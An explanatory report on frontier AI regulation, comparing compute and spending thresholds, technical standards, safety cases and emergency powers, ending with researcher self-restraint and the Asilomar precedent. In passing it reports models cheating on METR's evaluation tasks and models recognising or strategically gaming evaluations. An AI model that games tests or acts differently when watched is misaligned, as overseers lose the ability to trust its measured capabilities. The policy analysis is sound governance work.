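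A statute can answer all these questions, but two states might answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Companies would also have a reason to keep their totals just below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to American banking, where some customers split large payments to avoid the reports that institutions must file on transactions above $10,000. Regulators would have to audit training records to catch developers doing the same.

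A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous capability. This seems more direct, but it would give companies a reason not to look for such capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on developers' own research to learn about the risks. Developers and researchers also disagree about how to measure some of the worst properties, such as a tendency to deceive.

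Some risks don't come from a particular model. If a developer fails to protect a secret training method, a foreign government could steal it and build its own powerful model. Or an employee might sabotage the developer's internal safety systems.

Much of this argument is about laws that cover models one at a time. OpenAI made both o1 and o1-mini, so a law that covered the whole company once it had trained one large enough model could have reached o1-mini as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, but it has this benefit only if the duties extend to everything the company does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, adds extra duties for large companies. However, the safety framework it requires has to cover only their models above 10²⁶ operations, so a new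 model like o1-mini could still fall outside it.

### A trigger based on spending

The alternative is an entity-based trigger, which depends on a feature of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Their figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing, or combine the two.

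They expect the list of leading companies, and their spending, to change more slowly than the models. Legislators without a technical background can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

American drug law focuses on the product, which the company tests for years and which rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much of banking law applies to the bank itself, because a failure inside the bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks, because they keep changing their systems after release and one weak security process can endanger several models at once.

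Companies might try to escape a spending trigger by dividing the work among subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer's affiliates together when measuring its money. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks in other fields, such as labour law, which can treat several companies as one employer if they operate as a single business. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to hide a billion-dollar research programme would also be fairly obvious.

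The harder objection is that a small firm could build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues were wary of general company thresholds for this reason, citing DeepSeek as a small organisation with an influential model. They also worried about covering huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. A test limited to AI research spending would mostly exclude those companies, but it could still miss a small firm with a dangerous model.

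Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that companies at the leading edge will still pose distinct risks, such as new forms of deception during training, so a law for them would be needed even if it were not enough. That is a good reason to pass the law, but it would not address the risk from small firms. If the worst danger is a biological weapon, the harm could be just as great when the developer spent little on the model.

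Accountants will also have to decide what counts as AI research. A cloud company that designs its own chips and builds data centres for both customers and research could defend several different totals for its research spending. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation as well as training, so a company just under the threshold could cross it by spending more to protect its models. Legislators could avoid this by leaving safety spending out of the total.

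### Where laws and bills draw the line

California's SB 53 of 2025, the narrower law that followed the veto, combines both approaches. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places fuller duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same two tests. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as the three state frontier safety statutes that the federal FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override. An earlier federal draft could have done the same, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

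In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold and a separate financial test. The company has since circulated a draft bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also uses the framework to describe the bill's scope. Anthropic would be subject to the rules it proposes, so it has an interest in where the thresholds are set.

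Two other bills use very different criteria for coverage. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that relies on compute alone. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), relies on what a system cost and what it earned.

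| Law or proposal | Computing test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, by default | None |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million yearly revenue for fuller duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ | Middle tier: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending in three years. Top tier: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
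| Anthropic framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion yearly AI research spending |
| ARI blueprint | At least 10²⁶ | At least $100 million on training in the past year |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Over 10²⁶ | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | Over $1 billion yearly AI research spending |

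The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for its middle tier counts spending over three years, unlike the similar figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. A company could therefore reach that tier by spending an average of $333 million a year. The lowest tier has no financial threshold, so any developer that passes 10²⁶ operations has some duties.

The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test could leave a new system outside the law for its first months, because the system would have no earnings from the previous year. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra within three months. If regulators treated the two as separate systems, a model could be obsolete before the law covered it. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, so it would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

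### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies show how much the choice matters.

The first is a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on AI research and earns $2 billion from AI. It specialises in efficiency, and it trained its largest model, which has 60 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. The training took 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below every compute threshold in the table, yet the model is among the best at finding software flaws.

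The second is a start-up with $20 million in revenue. It downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to make it better at biology.

The third is a foreign laboratory that trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes the parameters. It has $150 million in revenue and spends $400 million a year on AI development, half of it on training. These figures have stayed the same for three years.

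| Law or proposal | Rich laboratory, small model | Start-up adapting an open model | Foreign open-weight laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission designates the model | Unclear | Yes, if it supplies the EU |
| California SB 53 | No | Basic duties at most | Basic duties |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Lowest tier at most | Middle tier |
| Anthropic framework | No | No | No |
| ARI blueprint | No | No | Yes |
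| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Yes | No | No |

Only the pure spending trigger reliably covers the rich laboratory. Every other American proposal in this comparison also requires a large training run, so a company that achieves the same results with less computing is not covered, however much it earns. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover the laboratory if its model had 100 billion parameters instead of 60 billion, because its training compute would rise to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

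Start-ups that modify existing frontier models are difficult to classify. The U.S. House of Representatives bill adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that used for the original training run. This stops a large developer from staying below the computing threshold by splitting one project into stages, but on one reading, it also makes a start-up a frontier developer if it makes a minor change to a model already above the threshold. If legislators exempt the start-up, they also exempt someone who removes the model's safeguards at similar cost. They could base the start-up's duties on how much it changes the model or on what the altered model can do, but someone would have to test the altered model.

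Several of these laws formally cover the foreign laboratory, but American officials may have few ways to make it comply if it has no staff, property or paying customers in the United States. The EU could at least restrict official sales in its own market, although people could still copy the files.

### How long the few stay few

If a law uses a fixed compute threshold, it could eventually cover too many developers while missing some dangerous models. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above the threshold. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing, so dangerous models can fall below it.

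Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. About 3,300 chips could then match what took 30,000 in the earlier example, even if the chips had not improved. They would cost about $100 million instead of $900 million, so many more companies could afford the project.

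A threefold yearly improvement is a reasonable middle estimate, but the uncertainty is wide. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly improvement of 2.8 times, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times. After two years, the equivalent of a 10²⁶ line could be anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate covers pretraining and leaves out gains from reasoning at the time of use, which could push the equivalent line lower.

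Meanwhile, more models will exceed the fixed compute thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (both 90 per cent ranges). The forecast counts models rather than companies, and a few companies can release dozens of models in a year. A hundred models above a threshold could come from a dozen or so developers, so the forecast does not prove that supervising developers individually will become impossible.

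Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier number. A moving threshold would suit officials who want to study the most advanced models. It would also release a model from the law whenever someone trained a large enough successor, although the older model would be as dangerous as before. Companies also might not know whether the law covered them, since developers often keep the size of their largest runs secret.

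The rules for changing a threshold may matter more than its initial value. ARI would have a regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and later replace it with a test of capabilities. Anthropic proposes a review at least once a year and expects that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

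The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. They would have to consider improvements in efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations became dangerous, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law. The restriction protects smaller companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but it also prevents the change the bill is most likely to need. A legislature could instead let officials lower the thresholds to a set minimum, or require a court or Congress to confirm each reduction.

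An expiry date is another way to revisit the choice. ARI's plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but the field changes too quickly for that to replace frequent reviews. If a threefold yearly gain continued for those nine years, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 5 × 10²¹, which a single chip from the earlier example could perform in about five months. That extrapolation is too long to rely on, but it illustrates how much could change before the law expired.

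Changes in how developers improve their models could also bring more companies to the frontier. In early 2025, Caputo expected more companies to get there by different routes if pretraining stopped being the main source of progress. Several leading companies had reportedly found their latest large pretraining runs disappointing. Leading models then trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and one estimate put the world's total stock at around 300 trillion, so developers could not keep multiplying their data for long. Caputo suggested that governments require more openness and watch other inputs, including data, computing at the time of use and new methods.

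The shift to reasoning has happened, but it has not yet brought many new developers in the United States. Caputo may still have been right that a pretraining threshold is weak. Large companies also have an advantage in the computing needed for reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which could explain why the industry remains concentrated.

### When the parameters are public

Open-weight models could end the concentration that matters for safety long before many companies can train frontier models. How soon depends on how long open models take to match the best closed ones. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that used the same general approach. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were on average about three months behind on its index of general capabilities.

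Those figures are for broad ability, and the delay may differ for hacking or biology. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber capability during 2027, about 4 to 16 months after Astra's release in September 2026. This is one official's forecast, but even 16 months would leave little time for legislation. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their first safety frameworks. Officials would review its thresholds only every two years, and an increase would take at least 180 days to come into force. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and its sponsors are still changing it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a November revision would preserve stronger state laws, but that the full text has not appeared.

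A law can require a developer to test and secure an open-weight model before publishing it, while only the developer has the parameters, provided that courts can enforce the law against that developer. After publication, even ARI's proposed emergency power to recall a model could not remove copies from thousands of private computers.

A government could try to regulate everyone who possesses a sufficiently dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that strict rules of this kind would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Enforcing such rules would also require officials to find copies of the model, which may mean inspecting private computers or requiring cloud companies to monitor what their customers run. Controls on large cloud services could still make heavy use harder, since a big model needs expensive hardware even when its parameters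 are free. These controls would do less to limit the use of smaller models that run on a few machines.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems that have spread well beyond the leading companies. They favour heavy spending on making infrastructure harder to attack, partly by giving defenders the best models. If open models are a year behind closed ones, a hospital or power company has about a year to use the closed models to find and fix its weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same ability. If open models were only three months behind, many would not finish in time.

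## What uniform technical standards can and cannot do for the most advanced systems

Once legislators have decided which developers a law covers, they must decide what to require of them. One option is to hold them all to the same technical standard, a published specification of tests, measures or processes. Governments do this for lifts, toys and medical devices, which leaves less to officials' judgement. Frontier AI is harder to standardise, because the models change quickly and researchers disagree about how to measure them.

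### How a standard is made

Most technical standards come from private organisations. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. A member proposes a standard, and if enough others agree to work on it, a committee of experts writes a draft. Members comment on the draft, often over several rounds, until the committee reaches consensus, which means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point. The members then vote, and the organisation publishes the text. At ISO the process usually takes about three years.

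A standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer makes it compulsory. A company can check its own product against the standard, or pay an independent body to test the product and issue a certificate.

Bicycle helmets show what a good standard needs. Under the European standard, a laboratory drops a helmet containing a dummy head onto an anvil, and the head's peak acceleration must not exceed 250 times that of gravity. The test works because helmets are much alike, manufacturers have known for decades how to make a good one, and engineers agree that peak acceleration is related to head injuries. It would be far less useful if helmets changed every three months or performed differently in a laboratory than on the road.

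### ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it. The organisation sets a policy on AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

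The standard can suit both a hospital and a frontier developer because it covers how an organisation manages AI and sets no limits on what a model can do. It doesn't specify a capability at which development must stop or a result that a model must achieve in a hacking test, so two developers could both be certified while accepting very different levels of risk. A certificate is useful evidence that a company has a system for dealing with risk, but weak evidence that its newest model is safe.

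### The delayed European standards

The EU gave standards a larger role. The AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which recognised European organisations write at the European Commission's request. Companies use these standards to show that their products comply with EU law, as the European Ombudsman explains. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities start by assuming it meets the matching legal requirement.

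In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, both missed the original April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. In May 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The rules will now apply in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028.

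The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the others are still in development. The law firm briefing *Horizon Scanner* (Arthur Cox, 2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals mainly with how a company organises its work. Committees seem to find it easier to agree on management than on how an AI system should perform.

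These standards cover particular uses of AI, so the delay is only indirect evidence about frontier models. But it isn't encouraging, since people understand recruitment software better than they understand the newest general-purpose systems.

European standards take six years on average to develop, and the Commission wants to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It has proposed clearer deadlines and wants to clarify when it can use "common specifications" as a back-up if a standard isn't ready. Even four years is longer than the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

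Campaigners also object to who writes the standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in the process. It describes independent experts as outnumbered and underfunded. In a letter to the group, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry supplied most of the more than 200 experts, but argued that highly technical standards need industry's knowledge. Both sides may be right. The imbalance would probably be worse for a frontier standard, because a few companies employ so many of the people who could write one.

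Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. The group complained to the European Ombudsman that the standards organisations need not disclose who works on the drafts and do not publish minutes of their meetings, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

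### Why the EU used a code of practice

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The AI Act's duties for their developers began in August 2025, long before a standards committee could have finished. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice, a voluntary document describing how developers can meet those duties.

Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission appointed thirteen experts in September 2024 to write the code, and that they took comments in plenary sessions and workshops. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung, who worked on the 2023 white paper, and Rishi Bommasani, who worked on the California report. The code came out in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline but only ten months after the experts were appointed.

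The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show their compliance another way.

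The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework and examines each of these models for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, adds safeguards and protects the parameters from theft. Before releasing the model in the EU, it gives the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It normally also has to bring in outside evaluators.

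The chapter mostly leaves the choice of tests and acceptable results to the developer. This made it quicker to write and easier to apply to new models, but two signatories can meet the same commitment in very different ways. The code also gives companies less legal protection than harmonised standards do. The European Parliamentary Research Service points out that only those standards bring a presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool.

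Complaints about influence continued under the quicker process. In June 2025, two campaign groups were preparing a complaint alleging that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Euronews.

### Why a fixed test is hard to write

A stricter regulator might want a single test with a pass mark. Measurements from 2026 show how difficult that would be.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model works with. If a law had imposed extra duties on models scoring above 80 per cent, it would have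 covered Astra only under the second harness.

A test of hacking ability could have the same problem as ARC-AGI-3, though ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger. A standard harness makes comparisons between companies fairer because they all use the same software, but it can understate the risk because an attacker will use whatever software works best. A safety regulator therefore probably also needs the higher score a system gets with the best software.

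The evaluation group METR had a different problem when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. The estimate is higher if cheating counts as success than if it counts as failure. Both choices are defensible, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test hasn't shown that it can do the task but has shown an ability that a regulator would want to know about.

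Tests also stop being informative once models reach the top scores. The best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. Six months later, Astra had passed 60 per cent even with the standard harness. A standards committee could take more than six months to agree on a first draft. Models also solved AISI's Zero Energy test sooner than the institute had predicted.

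Some models also recognise tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it thought someone was testing it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues warned in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that models may strategically change their behaviour to pass evaluations. A fixed public test is especially vulnerable because its questions can end up in training data. Buhl and colleagues thought regulators might increasingly need evidence from a model's internal workings, which even its developers do not understand well.

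Regulators can learn a great deal from tests, but it is hard to attach a legal duty to a single score that depends so much on choices the law would have to make in advance.

### Principles first, rules later

One way around this is to start with a broad duty and add detail as knowledge improves. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a rule, such as a requirement to test models with a named protocol, from a principle, such as a requirement to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Policymakers decide beforehand what a rule requires a company to do, but under a principle the company decides and a regulator judges whether it has done enough.

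Their approach has five steps:

1. The legislature requires developers to follow broad safety principles, with specific rules only where good practice is already clear.
2. Each developer works out how to comply and explains its choices to the regulator.
3. Regulators and independent evaluators check those choices closely, and regulators can order changes.
4. Regulators recruit experts until they can make these judgements without outside help.
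5. As good practices emerge, regulators turn them into rules.

The third step requires something close to bank-style supervision. Without it, companies would interpret the principles themselves, which is self-regulation. The third and fourth steps also make the approach expensive at first, because the regulator needs its best staff when it has the least experience.

Schuett and colleagues reviewed nine safety practices and found that some were ready for detailed rules in 2024. The table covers six of the nine.

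| Requirement | How specific it could be | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | Specific | Regulators can already list what they need |
| Letting outsiders report ordinary software flaws | Fairly specific | Software companies have established programmes for this |
| Marking AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Standards from other fields exist, though people can remove some marks |
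| Protecting models from theft | In between | Security agencies have relevant experience, but attacks on AI are new |
| Preventing misuse | Broad | The best methods change as models improve |
| Checking training data | Broad | Researchers don't fully understand which data create risks |

They recommended that most voluntary standards also start out broad, because too much detail can do harm even when a standard is not legally binding.

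The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if some of those assumptions are wrong. One is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can specify good ones. This is plausible, since a reviewer can find a flaw in an argument without being able to write a better one. But the reviewer also has to notice what the company left out, which may take almost as much expertise as writing the rule.

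Another assumption is that developers' interests differ from the public's. The paper acknowledges that this could favour either approach. A company that bends a broad principle to suit itself may also look for gaps in a detailed rule.

The small number of developers also supports the proposal, because the few companies it covers have the resources to handle uncertainty about what the law requires, whereas a start-up might give up.

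American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and later became more principle-based. Regulators who start with principles therefore can't assume that moving to detailed rules will always be better.

### Safety cases compared with rules

A regulator that relies on principles still needs a way to judge whether a company has met them. It could require each developer to submit a safety case. Several industries adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics argued that the existing rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of a whole system. In nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals, some regulators must now approve a safety case before granting a licence.

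Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules in several respects:

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Can become outdated and be hard to change | Developers can use methods that suit the new system |
| Finding good safety practices | The regulator's job | The developer's job |
| Outside scrutiny | Usually public, short and clear | May be long, technical and partly secret |
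| Consistency | Fairly objective | Depends heavily on the reviewer |
| Cost to the developer | Often lower, unless the rules are badly written | Often higher, with less legal certainty |
| Cost to the regulator | High to write and update, low to check | Possibly lower to set up, high to review |

They think the risk of regulatory capture could be an argument for either method. Lobbyists can influence how a rule that applies to everyone is written. A sympathetic reviewer can accept one company's weak safety case, and a regulator that never has to write a rule may develop less expertise of its own.

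Safety cases become more attractive when:

- experts can't say exactly which actions will make a system safe enough
- rules are slow to change once they exist
- developers know much more than regulators
- the possible harm is great
- the requirement covers few developers
- those developers can bear the cost.

Buhl and colleagues thought frontier AI probably met most of these conditions. They were less sure about the scale of the harm because experts disagreed about it. Having few developers keeps the total cost down, as it does with supervision, and lets reviewers respond faster and look more carefully. But Buhl and colleagues did not know how long the number of developers would stay small. If fifty companies each submitted a case every three months, a regulator would have to review 200 a year.

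### A safety case from claim to evidence

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model with a trillion parameters, pretrained with 10²⁶ operations. Anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI system monitors that use and reports suspected violations to staff.

The main claim is that the model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million a year. The developer supports this by arguing that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries. This "inability argument" consists of smaller claims that the model has not crossed particular red lines, which might include being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

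The evidence includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, experts' advice on where to set the red lines, and test results with the code that produced them. Outside testers add their own report. The developer also forecasts how much the model could improve after release, allowing a margin for a year of better prompting and software and for some further training. If improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

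A reviewer checks both the evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the main claim. The tests might be excellent but miss a dangerous ability nobody thought to look for, or the model might stay below every red line while one of the lines is in the wrong place.

Nobody could establish the main claim by watching the system. As a statistical rule of thumb, if an event never happens in n years of observation, its yearly probability is below 3/n with about 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the probability is below one in ten million would therefore take about 30 million years without an event, or one year without an event across 30 million comparable systems. The number in the claim depends on expert judgement about what the model can do and what it would take to kill that many people, even though it looks precise.

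The authors offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sound for a real system. The sketch's central argument, that the model is too weak to do serious damage, no longer works for some of the newest models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so the company can't make that argument about cyberattacks. It would have to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, that its monitoring catches attackers who get past them, and that nobody can steal the parameters. Each of these claims is hard to support, and users have often found ways around safeguards.

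Buhl and colleagues foresaw this change. Besides arguing that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, a developer could argue that controls contain it, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. In 2024 none of these alternatives had well-established methods. They thought developers should not deploy a sufficiently dangerous system until they could write an adequate safety case for it. A regulator that followed this advice would sometimes have to block a product that customers were waiting for.

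Critics of safety cases in other industries say these documents can give a false sense of security. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases for frontier AI until the methods are more robust, but want developers to start writing them now so that the methods improve. Their paper shares three authors with the one on principles, and both come mainly from the Centre for the Governance of AI, so their agreement is not independent support.

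### What common standards can do now

The weaknesses of safety cases are a good reason to keep common standards. If every developer runs the same test in the same way, a regulator can compare their results and ask why one model did much worse. Companies also know more clearly what the law expects. A member of the European drafting committee wrote in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* that harmonised standards would make compliance clearer, but not easier.

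Common standards also leave less room for favouritism in supervision. A company can challenge a misapplied rule in court more easily than a general judgement that its safety case is unconvincing.

Protecting model parameters is one of the parts of frontier safety that are ready for uniform technical standards. Much of the work resembles ordinary computer security, such as limiting who can copy files and checking staff who have access. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published graded security levels for AI models, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A regulator could choose a level for each kind of model, but it would have to revise the details as new attacks appeared.

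Incident reports could follow a common format, listing the model involved, the harm, when the developer noticed it and what the developer did. Officials could then combine reports more easily and spot the same fault at several companies. A common format would not remove disagreement about which events were serious enough to report.

A standard could also require developers to document their tests by stating which harness they used, how much computing power they allowed, how many attempts the model had, whether safeguards were on and how they scored cheating. Readers would then know why Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent differed, though not which was right. Regulators could agree on these disclosures well before they agreed on a pass mark.

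Standards and safety cases can also work together. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases to learn what works at the frontier, then write rules for later systems with similar capabilities. The first company to reach a dangerous capability would have to make an original argument, while followers could use tested methods. But if open-weight models are only three to twelve months behind the frontier, regulators would have little time to learn and write those rules. Europe's experience suggests they would need to write the first rules themselves instead of waiting for a standards committee.

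### A minimum that can rise but not fall

ARI proposes another combination, in which each developer would write its own safety framework but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for all of them. The frameworks would cover five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, harmful manipulation, autonomy and loss of control, and the automation of AI research. For each area, the developer would explain how it tests, why those tests are sufficient, which results would make it act, and when it would notify federal authorities.

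The regulator would review the minimum on a fixed cycle. It would draw on companies' practices, independent research, inspection findings and technical advice from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it would make the final decision. Government examiners would check both whether a developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers might later help check compliance, but the government would always judge the framework's quality.

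Under ARI's plan, the required level of safety could rise at each review but never fall. This would stop a company from weakening its commitments when a competitor releases a better model. Individual technical requirements could still be relaxed if new research made the same level of safety cheaper to achieve.

To use that exception, the regulator would have to show that the cheaper method was equally safe, which is difficult without an accepted measure of safety. It could therefore struggle to correct a requirement that was set too high or relied on a test that turned out to mean little. The rule against lowering the minimum would work best for protections that officials can compare fairly directly, such as controls on access to model parameters.

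ARI would also let the regulator raise the minimum after one company had demonstrated a stronger safeguard. The company might welcome this, since its rivals would have to bear the same cost. But it might hide a promising method to avoid being legally required to use it, although inspections would make that harder. The regulator would have to check that the safeguard suited other developers, including any that publish their models' parameters.

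Dangers could still appear between reviews, so ARI would let senior officials order an immediate halt to development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

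## Researcher ethics and company pledges as interim restraints

An emergency order to halt development, like the one ARI proposes, needs a statute to authorize it. Without one, the people who build a dangerous system decide whether to hold it back. Anyone who thinks a special law can wait therefore relies on those people's professional ethics and their employers' promises.

### How a small group can hold back

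Researchers who worry about a line of work can refuse to do it, agree with their peers to wait, or warn outsiders. This is usually easier when there are few of them. A few teams can meet and agree on what none of them will do for now, and if they publish their work, each can see whether the others keep their word. An employer that depends on rare expertise also has to listen when its experts object, because it can't easily replace them.

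In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. But in 2025 the company dropped its published promise not to build AI for weapons.

Staff at rival companies can also act together. In 2026 Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US military that Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up. Hundreds of employees of those two companies signed a joint letter in favour of limits on military use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in, which could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. Employees could see from the letter where their colleagues stood, but it did not bind either company.

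### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists went further in the 1970s. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was doing recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different species. He was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments.

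By the summer of 1973, other researchers, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had gone ahead and inserted a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it still worked. Several scientists who heard about this at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, and the academy turned to Berg for advice.

In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group of leading biologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* lists their three recommendations: a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a conference. Their open letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

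About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should resume under precautions matched to the hazard of each experiment. They also recommended postponing certain experiments.

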